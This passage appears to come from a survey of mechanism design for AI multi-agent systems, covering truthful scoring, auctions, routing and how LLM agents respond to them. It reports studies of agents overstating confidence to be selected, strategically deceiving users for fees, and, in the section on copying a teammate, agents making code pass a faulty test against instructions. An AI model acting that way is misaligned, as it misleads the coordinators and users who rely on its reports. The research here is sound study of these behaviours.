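The agent can affect only the last term, which is zero when it reports q. An agent with a belief of 0.7 earns an average of 0.79 by reporting honestly and 0.75 by claiming 0.9. If the penalty were the distance between r and y instead of its square, the same agent would do best by reporting 1.

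The guarantee depends on the agent caring only about the score. But a coordinator asks for confidence because it wants to act on it, and the agent may care about what the coordinator does. Suppose each unit of reported confidence brings the agent a benefit b, perhaps because confident agents get more computing time. The coordinator audits with probability ε, and an audited report costs the agent K times its squared error. Leaving out terms that the report doesn't affect, the agent's expected payoff is

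br − εK(r − q)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

r = q + b/(2εK).

With b = 1, ε = 0.1 and K = 50, the agent overstates its confidence by 0.1. Reducing this to 0.01 would require making the penalty ten times as large or auditing every report.

If the coordinator knew b, it could subtract 0.1 from every report, but it would lose some information because every agent with a belief of 0.9 or more would report 1. It could also cancel the benefit by charging b for each unit of confidence. Both corrections fail if agents value computing time differently and the coordinator doesn't know by how much.

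A strict cutoff is worse than a gradual benefit. Many systems act only on the few most confident contributions, so a tiny exaggeration can bring the whole benefit of selection. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that if an agent needs to overstate its belief by d to be selected, gains b from selection and faces a Brier score with weight η, the lie pays whenever

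b > ηd².

However large η is, agents close enough to the cutoff will still gain by lying.

### Audited Pivot Scoring

Zhou and colleagues propose Audited Pivot Scoring, a mechanism that combines a proper scoring rule with the Clarke payment and payment by results. Each round has four steps.

1. Every agent produces a contribution, such as a set of documents for a search query, and reports the probability that it is relevant.
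2. The coordinator selects the agents with the highest reports for a limited number of positions.
3. It audits every contribution with the same fixed probability, whatever the report was and whether or not it selected the agent.
4. It pays each agent according to a formula.

The formula for agent i's payment is

−Gᵢ − Pᵢ + (zᵢ/ε)[xᵢyᵢ + ηS(rᵢ, yᵢ)].

The first term cancels Gᵢ, the benefit the agent gets from being selected. Pᵢ is the Clarke payment, calculated from the reports. The audit indicator zᵢ is 1 if the coordinator audits the contribution and 0 otherwise, and dividing by the audit rate ε makes up for the rounds without an audit. The value of the agent's position is xᵢ, or 0 if the coordinator didn't select the agent, and yᵢ is 1 if the contribution proves relevant.

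Averaged over audits and outcomes, the agent's payoff is

xᵢqᵢ − Pᵢ + ηS̄(rᵢ; qᵢ),

where S̄ is the expected score. By the VCG argument, the first two terms together are highest when the coordinator makes the selection that an honest report would produce. Many reports can lead to that selection, but only the honest one also maximizes the score. Honesty is therefore the agent's single best choice, whatever the others report. The mechanism also avoids the weakness in Mezzetti's, because the coordinator learns the results from audits and doesn't have to ask an indifferent agent.

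Suppose there is one position, and its value, the benefit of selection and the weight of the score are all 1. An agent believes its contribution has a 0.6 chance of being relevant, and its rival reports 0.7. The table shows how the agent's expected payoff changes if it reports 0.71 to get selected.

| Payment rule | Change in payoff from lying |
|---|---|
| Brier score only | +0.99 |
| Brier score, with the benefit of selection cancelled | −0.01 |
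| Audited Pivot Scoring | −0.11 |

The second rule, which Zhou and colleagues take from a 2011 paper by Craig Boutilier, is already truthful. The new mechanism adds the 0.1 of expected relevance that the group loses when the worse contribution wins, which gives more protection when agents calculate their payoffs imprecisely.

The guarantee assumes that agents are risk-neutral, care only about the current round, and act alone, and that their contributions are fixed before they report. It also assumes that the coordinator knows exactly what selection is worth to them. This is demanding, and if the coordinator controls the benefit of being selected, it may be simpler not to grant that benefit. The mechanism makes more sense when selection unavoidably brings something of known value, such as paid traffic.

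In the main experiments, six agents competed for two positions on 200 web-search queries. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two on each. The experiments differed in who chose the reports.

In the first setting, the language models chose without help. Telling them that selection brought a benefit raised their stated confidence by 0.218 compared with simply asking again. Of the agents that would have missed the cutoff, 95.8% reported enough confidence to pass it. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still passed. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Audited Pivot Scoring in this setting, so there is no evidence that it makes these models honest when they choose without help.

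In the second experiment, a tool listed the expected payoff of every permitted report, and the language model made the final choice.

| Payment rule | Average gap between report and belief | Agents passing the cutoff by exaggerating | Selections matching honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Score with benefit cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

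Cancelling the benefit of exaggerating accounted for nearly all of the effect. Fewer agents passed the cutoff under Audited Pivot Scoring, but the simpler rule led to the right selection more often. Under the flawed rule, agents with the tool exaggerated more than those without it, perhaps because the tool showed them exactly when a lie would benefit them. They could also see their rivals' reports.

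In the third experiment, a program replaced the language models' judgment and always picked the report with the highest expected payoff. Audited Pivot Scoring then matched the honest selection on 99.2% of queries. In a second environment, where specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, Audited Pivot Scoring raised the success rate of the two selected diagnoses from 62.7% under the Brier score to 90.7%. These are the most impressive results, but they mainly confirm that the formula works for an agent that maximizes its payoff. They would be directly relevant if an owner installed such a program to choose its agent's reports, which an owner could do.

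Zhou and colleagues also used the program to test the effect of imprecise calculation. When they added random errors to the payoffs, agents' mistakes changed the selection in 11.2% of cases under Audited Pivot Scoring and 18.6% under the simpler rule. Errors by the coordinator were more serious. When it misjudged by 5% how much selection benefits an agent, only 46.5% of selections matched the honest ones under Audited Pivot Scoring, and about 15% under the simpler rule. A coordinator will rarely know the value of selection to another company's agent that precisely.

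Rare audits also make payments more variable. With a 10% audit rate, the payment for an audited result is ten times as large, and in more than half the rounds the coordinator audits nobody. Compared with full auditing, the variance of payments was 15 times as high on the search task and 30 times as high on the database task. Honesty remains the best strategy on average, but only for agents that are risk-neutral and can pay what they owe.

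### When lost trust is the only penalty

Some principals can't charge an agent for a false report and can only stop using it. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study this case in *The Confidence Game*. A user can do a task alone at a cost, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent privately knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is able, or whether it is honest or strategically seeking as many fees as possible. The game lasts two rounds, and the user sees a result only after delegating.

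Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent never reports honestly in equilibrium when its report affects its income. In an equilibrium, neither the agent nor the user can gain by changing their behavior alone. If the user expected every report to be honest, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation.

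How much the agent exaggerates depends on its reputation and its patience. Let κ be the weight the agent puts on the current fee relative to the next one, and ρ its chance of success on a hard task. The table covers users who delegate only after a confident report.

| Reputation if strategic agents always claim high confidence | When the agent exaggerates on every hard task |
|---|---|
| Survives even a failure | Always |
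| Survives a success but not a failure | If κ > 1 − ρ |
| Doesn't survive either result | If κ > 1 |

In the remaining cases, the agent exaggerates on some hard tasks but not all. If it succeeds on 15% of hard tasks, for example, the threshold in the second row is 0.85. Greater trust can make matters worse because a user who thinks the agent is probably honest forgives failures more easily.

Agents can also understate their confidence, but only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. This requires the user to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest. In such an equilibrium, a strategic agent reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones.

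Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Where the theory predicts that an agent will always exaggerate, the model did so 72% of the time. It may have exaggerated less than predicted because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a confident report. Its average estimate was 68%, when the user was certain to delegate.

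On real mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It overstated its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when asked directly and by 19.2 points inside the game. Its confidence was also less informative inside the game, where the gap between its average confidence in right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9.

In the two-round game, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains that an honest agent would bring. Knowing how the agent exaggerates would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports omit the information needed to recover the rest. Unlike this user, a coordinator can audit work it didn't select, as in Audited Pivot Scoring, so an agent can't hide its failures by getting itself rejected.

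### Effort that nobody sees

An agent can report quality truthfully without having tried hard, and scoring its predictions can reward bad work. An agent that predicts failure and then deliberately fails gets a perfect Brier score of 1, while an honest agent with a 0.7 chance of success averages 0.79. Audited Pivot Scoring has the same problem. Suppose an agent with a 0.7 chance of success beats a rival with a 0.6 chance for a position worth 1. With a score weight of 1, its expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.79 = 0.89. It would get 1 by submitting something useless and predicting failure. Zhou and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that contributions are fixed before agents report.

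Porter and colleagues' payments avoid this flaw, because an agent that fails on purpose loses the value it would have created. But their example has one agent per task. When several agents work on a shared result, the coordinator may not be able to tell who contributed what.

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a team of n agents whose individual efforts are hidden. The coordinator sees only their total effort plus random noise with variance G(n)σ², where G rises ever more steeply as the team grows. Each agent receives a fixed amount plus a share b of the measured result. An effort of e costs it ½ce², so it chooses e = b/c. If each unit of effort is worth v to the coordinator and r is the agents' aversion to risk, the best share is

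b = v/(1 + rcG(n)σ²).

A larger share would make agents work harder but also expose them to more noise, for which the coordinator has to compensate them. Suppose v, r and c are all 1, σ² is 0.1 and G(n) is n².

| Agents | Best share for each | Coordinator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Three agents are better than five here because a larger team is harder to measure. Ray shows that when G is a power of n, as in this example, a coordinator facing noisier measurements should shrink the team and leave the share unchanged. This result is exact only if team size can vary continuously, but here it must be a whole number.

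The three agents' shares add up to more than the whole result, so each agent has to pay a fixed fee in advance. This arrangement also depends on an owner with money. The model assumes that agents dislike risk. Ray suggests that an AI agent might dislike it because a very low payoff could use up its budget and shut it down. If agents were indifferent to risk, the best share would be the full v for any team size, and noise would no longer limit the team.

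Adding a supervisor makes measurement more accurate, but the supervisor's effort is hidden too. In Ray's model, the supervisor also receives a share of the measured result, and it monitors the team only to make its own pay less variable. Its best monitoring effort is proportional to √r, where r is its risk aversion, so a risk-neutral supervisor does no monitoring. A coordinator that appoints such an agent to check the others would have to reward it for something other than the measured result, such as finding errors the coordinator had planted.

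## Do language models tell the truth when a mechanism rewards it?

A truthful mechanism makes honesty an agent's best strategy, but a language model may not choose its best strategy. It can lie when honesty would serve it better, which undermines the guarantees in the previous sections. It can also report honestly when a lie would get it a better outcome. This second mistake helps a coordinator that uses a manipulable rule such as the Borda count, but the protection may disappear when a more capable model replaces the current one.

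### Bidding in a second-price auction

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested for the first mistake in a sealed-bid second-price auction. Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, so the third should have bid 90, won and paid 65. Two Llama models each played 30 auctions. As the third agent, Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100, while Llama 4 Scout bid 90 every time. The third agent won all 60 auctions.

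A coordinator that checked only who won would have seen no difference between the models. The inaccurate bids were harmless only because the next-highest value was as low as 65.

This evidence is limited because it comes from two older models and one set of values. In the first run, the program that read Scout's answers took the first number it found as the bid, which made Scout look less truthful than it was. The figures above come from a corrected run.

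Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran a larger test with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. Four older models tended to bid too little. On average, GPT-4o bid $3.30 below its value and Gemma 3 27B $5.30 below. In their written plans, the models most often said they would bid just under their value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o stated this aim about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, so it seems to have been following a habit rather than looking for an advantage. People tend to bid too much instead. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, cite an experiment in which 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and only 6% below it.

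Newer models do much better. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid an average of only 3 cents away from their true values. Zhu and colleagues also tested a description of the same payment rule that left out the words "second-highest". They called the highest bid by any other player the "price to win" and told the models that a higher bid would win the item at that price. With this wording, Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70 and Gemini's to $2.24, while the two GPT models still bid truthfully.

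In 145 plans, most of them written under this wording, Sonnet 5 worked out the correct strategy for a different auction, one in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two-thirds of one's value. Bidding a third below the average value of $24.50 means underbidding by about $8.20, which is most of the error.

Models may therefore be honest partly because they recognize a textbook auction. A coordinator that invents its own payment rule, or describes a standard one in unusual words, can't rely on that recognition to keep models honest.

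### Lies that pay

Shah and colleagues also ran first-price auctions, in which bidders gain by understating their values. GPT-5 mini's bids were, on average, within 0.1% of the theoretically optimal bid, which was again two-thirds of its value. In second-price auctions, its bids were within 0.2% of its true value. As mechanism design assumes, the model bid truthfully only when that was the best strategy. GPT-4o's average errors were 28% in first-price auctions and 9% in second-price auctions.

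Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, looked for both mistakes in matching. Five agents ranked five places, such as jobs or schools, and a mechanism assigned one to each. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or on GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. They knew the rules and everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find, but the prompts didn't say whether honesty was best. Three of the five mechanisms were new to this report:

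- Top trading cycles lets agents swap the priorities they hold at different places.
- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance runs deferred acceptance again after removing applications that displaced another agent but came to nothing.
- The Boston mechanism makes every acceptance final at once, so an agent that lists a popular place first may find its second choice already taken.

| Mechanism | Is honesty a dominant strategy? | Honest rankings |
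|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship in random order | Yes | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, higher with GPT |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% |
| Boston | No | By far the lowest |

The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance come from two sets of preferences that an earlier experiment had used with people. About 55% of people were honest under the ordinary version, which rewards honesty, and 70% under the adjusted one. The AI agents were more honest than people under both versions, and unlike people, they were more honest under the ordinary version than under the adjusted one.

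Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported often got a better place than if everyone had been honest. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreporting often got them a worse one, even when some lie would have helped. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's own lie, since other agents may have lied in the same trial. Still, the agents seem to have misjudged both when and how to lie. Gemini often lied under top trading cycles, where it could gain nothing, and some agents chose one lie when another would have worked better.

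GPT-5.2 misreported more often when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were the same. Some agents also named the mechanism or its dominant strategy without a hint from the prompt, which again suggests they were drawing on textbook knowledge.

A test of strategic voting could distinguish a model that won't lie from one that can't work out which lie would help it. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed such a test in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, with 600 elections under five rules: plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and a rule based on pairwise majorities. Each election has five voters and three to five options. The model knows its own preferences and the other four ballots. A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120, and records which dishonest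 ballots would produce a result the model prefers to the one it would get by voting honestly. In half the elections, no dishonest ballot would improve the result for the model.

The model votes under four prompts. One asks for an honest ballot, one asks for the best possible winner, one stresses the importance of honest voting, and one casts the model as an expert. If a model voted honestly under the first prompt but found profitable lies under the second, its honesty would be a choice rather than an inability to find such lies. The scoring also separates lies that work, lies that fail, and lies told when no lie could help. The last category is too broad because it includes harmless changes, such as reordering the lower places on a plurality ballot.

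Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published baselines but no results for language models. In elections where a profitable lie exists, a random ballot improves the outcome for the voter 22% of the time, so a model would have to beat that rate to show any strategic skill.

### Do simpler rules help?

Two mechanisms can have the same outcomes and payments, yet one may make it much easier to see that honesty is best. Suppose an agent values a machine hour at 10. In a sealed-bid auction, the worst result of bidding 10 is to gain nothing, while the best result of bidding 12 is to win at a price of zero and gain 10. To see that bidding 12 is never better than bidding 10, the agent has to compare the two for every bid its rivals might make.

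In a clock auction, the price rises in steps and bidders drop out. The last one left wins and pays the price at which its final rival left. If the item is worth 10 to an agent and the price is 6, leaving brings nothing, while staying with a plan to leave at 10 can't bring a loss. Once the price passes 10, leaving still brings nothing, and staying can only bring nothing or a loss. Whenever the agent could deviate from its plan to leave at 10, the worst outcome of following the plan is therefore at least as good as the best outcome of deviating. This makes the clock auction obviously strategyproof, a standard Shengwu Li introduced in 2017 and one the sealed-bid auction fails.

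Li found that people bid more truthfully in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) questions whether this is because clock auctions are obviously strategyproof. Showing bidders a rising clock while they still submit a sealed bid removes about half of the difference. Letting them decide step by step, the feature that makes the auction obviously strategyproof, removes only a further 12%, which is not statistically significant.

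The clock also cut average underbidding from $2.67 to about $0.50 among the four older language models that Zhu and colleagues tested, although the models weren't told when their rivals dropped out. In the sealed-bid auction, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95 when the prompt explained that a bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays. It fell to $1.29 when the prompt described what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one. Asking agents to predict the other bids increased the error by $0.76.

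Agents' bids improved after the first explanation, but none of the 600 plans they then wrote repeated the explanation's point. A coordinator therefore can't judge from a subagent's stated reasoning whether an explanation has worked.

Newer models have little to gain from a clock auction, since they already bid truthfully in a sealed-bid auction with standard wording. The clock format can even cause problems. Under one description of the clock auction, Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out within about $0.49 of its value, or roughly one price step, but under another it missed by $2.12. In Shah and colleagues' clock auctions, GPT-5 mini stated the dominant strategy at the start and never completed the step-by-step procedure.

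Simplicity may matter even when a mechanism isn't obviously strategyproof. Hoshino and colleagues' agents were almost always honest under serial dictatorship, even though they submitted full rankings in advance, a format that isn't obviously strategyproof. They were less honest under top trading cycles, which is also strategyproof but harder to follow.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

Mechanism design treats honesty as a response to payoffs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments in which an agent's honesty also depended heavily on what its teammates had done. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent that cheated made its program pass the faulty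 test, which falsely suggested that the program was correct.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

If agents behave this way because they respond to incentives and the record shows that cheating succeeds, a cheat that failed should deter them. Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had received a penalty. Cheating fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

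Some of this cheating may not have been copying. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% of agents working alone cheated without having seen anyone else do it. An agent can also learn how to pass the test from a teammate's cheat, and even anonymous cheating code raised the number of cheaters from 4 to 12 out of 60. The setup also wasn't a truthful mechanism, since the automatic check accepted code that cheated and rejected correct code. The results therefore don't show that agents would copy a false bid in a second-price auction.

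These results cast doubt on whether a coordinator can deter false reports just by letting subagents see that others were caught. The audit calculation in the previous section assumes that an agent weighs the penalty against the gain, and many of these agents evidently didn't. Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

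Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Early warnings also help. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat was unlabeled, but 82% cheated if the record had already marked it as accepted.

The effect also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new subagent for each task may remove most of the effect, as long as the new subagent can't see the old record.

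## How do truthful auctions assign work among AI agents?

A coordinator can assign work through a reverse auction, in which agents bid a price for doing a task and the lowest bid wins. Suppose three agents can do a task at private costs of 3, 5 and 9. If the winner received its own bid, the cheapest agent would do best by asking for just under 5. In the truthful version, which mirrors the second-price auction, the winner receives the second-lowest bid, which is 5, and makes a profit of 2.

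This is the VCG mechanism with costs counted as negative values. Without the cheapest agent, another would do the work at a cost of 5, so the cheapest agent receives the 5 it saves the others.

### Paying 18 for work that costs 2

Getting truthful bids can cost the coordinator much more when a job has several steps. Suppose one agent can do the first step at a cost of 1, another can do the second step at a cost of 1, and a rival can do the whole job at a cost of 10. The coordinator hires the pair. VCG pays each member what the job would cost without them, which is 10, minus the other member's cost of 1. Each gets 9, so the coordinator pays 18 for work that costs 2.

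Hiring the pair saves 8, and each member receives its own cost plus the full 8, so the coordinator pays for the same saving twice and spends 18 in total. If the winners received their own bids instead, the pair could ask for at most 10 between them before the rival won. The truthful auction therefore costs at least 8 more in this case.

VCG's overpayment grows with the number of steps. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009) gives an example in which n zero-cost agents together compete with a rival whose cost is 1. VCG pays each of the n agents 1, or n in total.

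*Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts* (2009) notes that any truthful mechanism must sometimes pay agents more than their costs. Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos studied the ratio of the total payment to the cost of the cheapest alternative that shares no step with the winning one. According to *Frugality ratios and improved truthful mechanisms for vertex cover*, they found that this ratio can reach the number of steps under VCG and many similar mechanisms. Later work proved that it can reach at least half that number under any truthful mechanism for such problems.

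A coordinator can pay less by favoring the rival. Suppose it subtracts 5 from the rival's bid of 10 before comparing bids. The pair now wins only if its total cost is below 5, so each member receives 5 minus the other's cost of 1, which is 4, and the coordinator pays 8. But if each member's cost were 3, the coordinator would hire the rival, whose cost is 10, even though the pair could do the work for 6.

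### IEMAS

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that matches clients' requests to AI agents with limited capacity. The platform predicts the answer quality, delay and cost of every possible match. An agent that has already processed a conversation can reuse stored computations, so the predictions favor sending follow-up questions to the same agent.

A match is worth δ × quality − (1 − δ) × delay to the client, where δ is the weight the client puts on quality. The platform subtracts each match's predicted cost from this value and finds the set of matches with the highest total. Each client pays the cost of its own match plus the harm it does to other clients. Suppose two clients want the same slot, which is worth 10 to one and 7 to the other, and serving either costs 2. The first client gets the slot and pays 2 + 5 = 7, because the other client's match would have created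 7 − 2 = 5 points of welfare.

Liu and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for clients and that clients' payments always cover the agents' costs. They assume in the proof that agents are honest, although they claim in the paper's summary that agents will report their capabilities truthfully. The platform calculates each agent's cost from token counts and the agent's price list, and pays the agent that amount. An agent therefore doesn't report its costs separately, but it has the same incentive to inflate its prices as a bidder who is paid the amount it bids.

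Clients may not have much to report either. In the published algorithm, the platform calculates their valuations from its own predictions, so the weight δ seems to be their only private information.

In tests on multi-turn conversations, IEMAS had an average cost about a third lower than MFRouter, a rival router, and 27% lower than RouterDC, the cheapest rival. On a second set of conversations, IEMAS cost slightly more than MFRouter. These comparisons mainly measure the value of reusing stored computations. To test truthfulness, Liu and colleagues ran 100 rounds with scripted bidders that were honest, always bid too high, always bid too low, or bid at random. The honest bidder earned the most, as the VCG formula implies.

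### The error-aware reverse auction

A provider may know more than the platform about how well its model will handle a query. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, therefore ask providers to make the predictions. Each provider reports its cost c and the probability p that the buyer's evaluator will accept its answer. If a good answer is worth V to the buyer, the bid's score is

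Vp − c.

The provider with the highest score answers the query if that score is positive. The buyer pays it V if the evaluator accepts the answer and nothing if the evaluator rejects it, minus the runner-up's score in both cases. This is close to Porter and colleagues' payment by results, except that the evaluator can be wrong.

In one of the simulations, V is 20. The best provider has a 95% chance of success and a cost of 13.8, for a score of 5.25, and the runner-up's score is 4.81. If the evaluator is accurate, the winner receives 15.19 for an accepted answer and owes 4.81 for a rejected one. After costs, it gains 1.39 or loses 18.61. Its average profit is 0.44, but one rejection cancels the profit from 13 accepted answers. Chen and colleagues assume that providers are indifferent to risk, and suggest that each keep a reserve to cover negative payments.

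The auction gives providers a reason to report the score truthfully, but not the probability and cost behind it. The winner could claim a 100% chance of success and a cost of 14.75 and get the same score and result. A coordinator therefore shouldn't use the reported probability for other decisions, such as whether to check the answer. The score also reflects what the evaluator will accept rather than what the user needs. If the evaluator favors long answers, an honest provider can bid more for queries that its model answers at length.

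The proof assumes that a provider learns nothing new about its own chance of acceptance from rivals' scores. This assumption could easily fail, since low scores from strong rivals may be a sign that the query is hard. If rivals' scores can shift a provider's belief by at most δ, the provider can gain at most Vδ by lying. With V = 20, a shift of two percentage points allows a gain of up to 0.4, nearly as much as the winner's average profit.

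Errors can also send a query to the wrong provider. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss of welfare is at most

2VL(M₁ + M₂),

where M₁ and M₂ measure the evaluator's errors and the providers' errors in predicting the evaluator, and L is the steepness of the curve that turns a model's suitability for a query into a probability of success. For the logistic curve, L is 1/4. If both errors are 0.1, the loss is at most 2, out of the 5.25 that the best provider could create.

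Chen and colleagues also tested the auction on recorded answers from 11 older models. On each of six benchmarks, it gave better average quality over a range of costs than five other routing methods. The improvement over the best of them was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for programming problems, but less than 0.001 on a test of common sense. A small trained network, rather than the providers, produced the bids by predicting whether each model would answer correctly. The tests therefore measure how well such predictions route queries, but not whether providers would bid honestly.

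With the auction, the buyer's computation took about 0.04 seconds whether there were 3 or 11 models, while a central router's rose from 0.12 to 0.38 seconds. But the buyer has to send every query to every provider, so providers that lose the auction also see the user's prompt.

### STAR

In *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind IEMAS, designed STAR to reduce overpayment in workflows. Each provider reports only its cost per unit of work. The coordinator already knows which providers can do each step, how many tokens the step needs, and how much work a provider saves by continuing from its own previous step. A new provider has to process the accumulated context again, so choosing the cheapest provider for each step may not give the cheapest workflow.

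Truthfulness depends on one property, which is that a provider never gets more work by reporting a higher cost. To see why this holds, suppose the coordinator minimizes total reported cost. Let q be the provider's workload when it reports z, and q′ its workload when it reports a higher cost z′. Let R and R′ be the other providers' total costs in the two cases. Each assignment is the cheapest at its own report, so

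zq + R ≤ zq′ + R′ and z′q′ + R′ ≤ z′q + R.

Adding the two inequalities gives (z′ − z)(q′ − q) ≤ 0, so q′ can't be greater than q. ∎

The coordinator pays for each unit of work at the highest report with which the provider would still have received it. Suppose a provider gets three units if it reports less than 4, one unit if it reports between 4 and 6, and nothing above that. With a true cost of 2 per unit, it reports honestly, gets all three units and receives 4 + 4 + 6 = 14. In general, a provider that reports b receives

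b · q(b) + ∫ q(z) dz,

where the integral runs from b to the highest cost the provider could have. A provider that is the only one able to do a step always receives that highest cost for it.

The same proof works if the coordinator replaces each report with any score that rises with it. STAR uses the virtual cost from Roger Myerson's theory of optimal auctions,

c + F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that the provider's cost is at most c, and f(c) is the corresponding density. If the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from a to d, the virtual cost is 2c − a.

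Suppose provider X's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9, and provider Y's anywhere from 4 to 8. The table compares STAR with an ordinary second-price reverse auction for one unit of work.

| True costs | Second-price auction | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| X 3, Y 6 | Hires X for 6 | Hires X for 4.5 |
| X 5, Y 6 | Hires X for 6 | Hires Y for 6.5 |

When X's cost is 3, its virtual cost is 5 and the other provider's is 8. X would win with any report up to 4.5, so it is paid 4.5. When X's cost is 5, its virtual cost rises to 9, and the coordinator hires the other provider, which costs more, and pays it more. Averaged over all possible costs, the savings outweigh such losses. Liu and colleagues prove that no other deterministic truthful mechanism that covers providers' costs has a lower expected payment.

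That result assumes that providers' costs are independent, that the coordinator knows their distributions, and that virtual costs never fall as true costs rise. If the coordinator has the wrong distributions, it may pay more than necessary, but honest reporting remains a dominant strategy as long as the coordinator's scores still rise with reported costs.

STAR needs an exact optimizer, but in the tests with up to 64 steps, finding the assignment and all the payments took less than 0.8 seconds. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) examines a faster, greedy method in a market that uses VCG payments. The method always found the best allocation when any two shared resources supported groups of services that were either separate or nested one inside the other. When two groups partly overlapped, it missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds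 under high load, and truthfulness also failed.

Liu and colleagues tested STAR on artificial workflows with simulated providers that reported honestly. In four workflows modeled on writing, programming, web development and legal work, it reduced payments by only 0.4% to 1.4% compared with a truthful mechanism that minimizes reported cost. In those tests, every cost in a provider's range was equally likely. When the shapes of the cost distributions differed strongly between providers, STAR reduced payments by 22% to 31%. The savings therefore depend on how real providers' costs are distributed, which the simulations did not measure.

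### Buying and selling an unfinished task

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, an agent buys a task in its current state, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the reward instead. An agent's profit is the sale price or reward it receives, minus the price it paid for the task and its running costs.

Suppose a finished report pays 100, and a researcher is selling its notes to one of two writers. Writing the report costs the first writer 10 and the second 20, so the notes are worth 90 to the first and 80 to the second. The table shows three auction rules.

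| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second price with subsidy | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Second price without subsidy | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| First price | Its own bid | The same amount | 0 |

Under the first two rules, bidding honestly is a dominant strategy for an agent that considers only the current sale. An agent that looks further ahead might overbid now to drive a rival out of the market. Under the first-price rule, even a short-sighted agent gains by bidding below its valuation.

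All three rules work badly when only one agent wants to buy. In a test with translation agents, a lone buyer paid nothing under the subsidized rule, and the platform owed the seller 88 cents on a task that paid a dollar. Without subsidies, sellers received almost nothing and couldn't cover their costs. As they went bankrupt, the agents that had sold to them lost their buyers, until the market failed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the market. Under the first-price rule, only two of the four methods for learning to bid worked reliably with two agents per step, but all four worked with four agents per step.

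The main experiments used the first-price rule, which avoided subsidies but gave up truthfulness. Language models did the work, but small neural networks set the bids and learned to shade them for profit. To explain this choice, the paper cites evidence from *MarketBench* (2026) that language models misjudge their own chances of success and token costs. *MarketBench* also stresses that market mechanisms depend on agents pricing their costs accurately. In the second-price tests, the software set each bid equal to the agent's estimated valuation, so no agent could misreport it.

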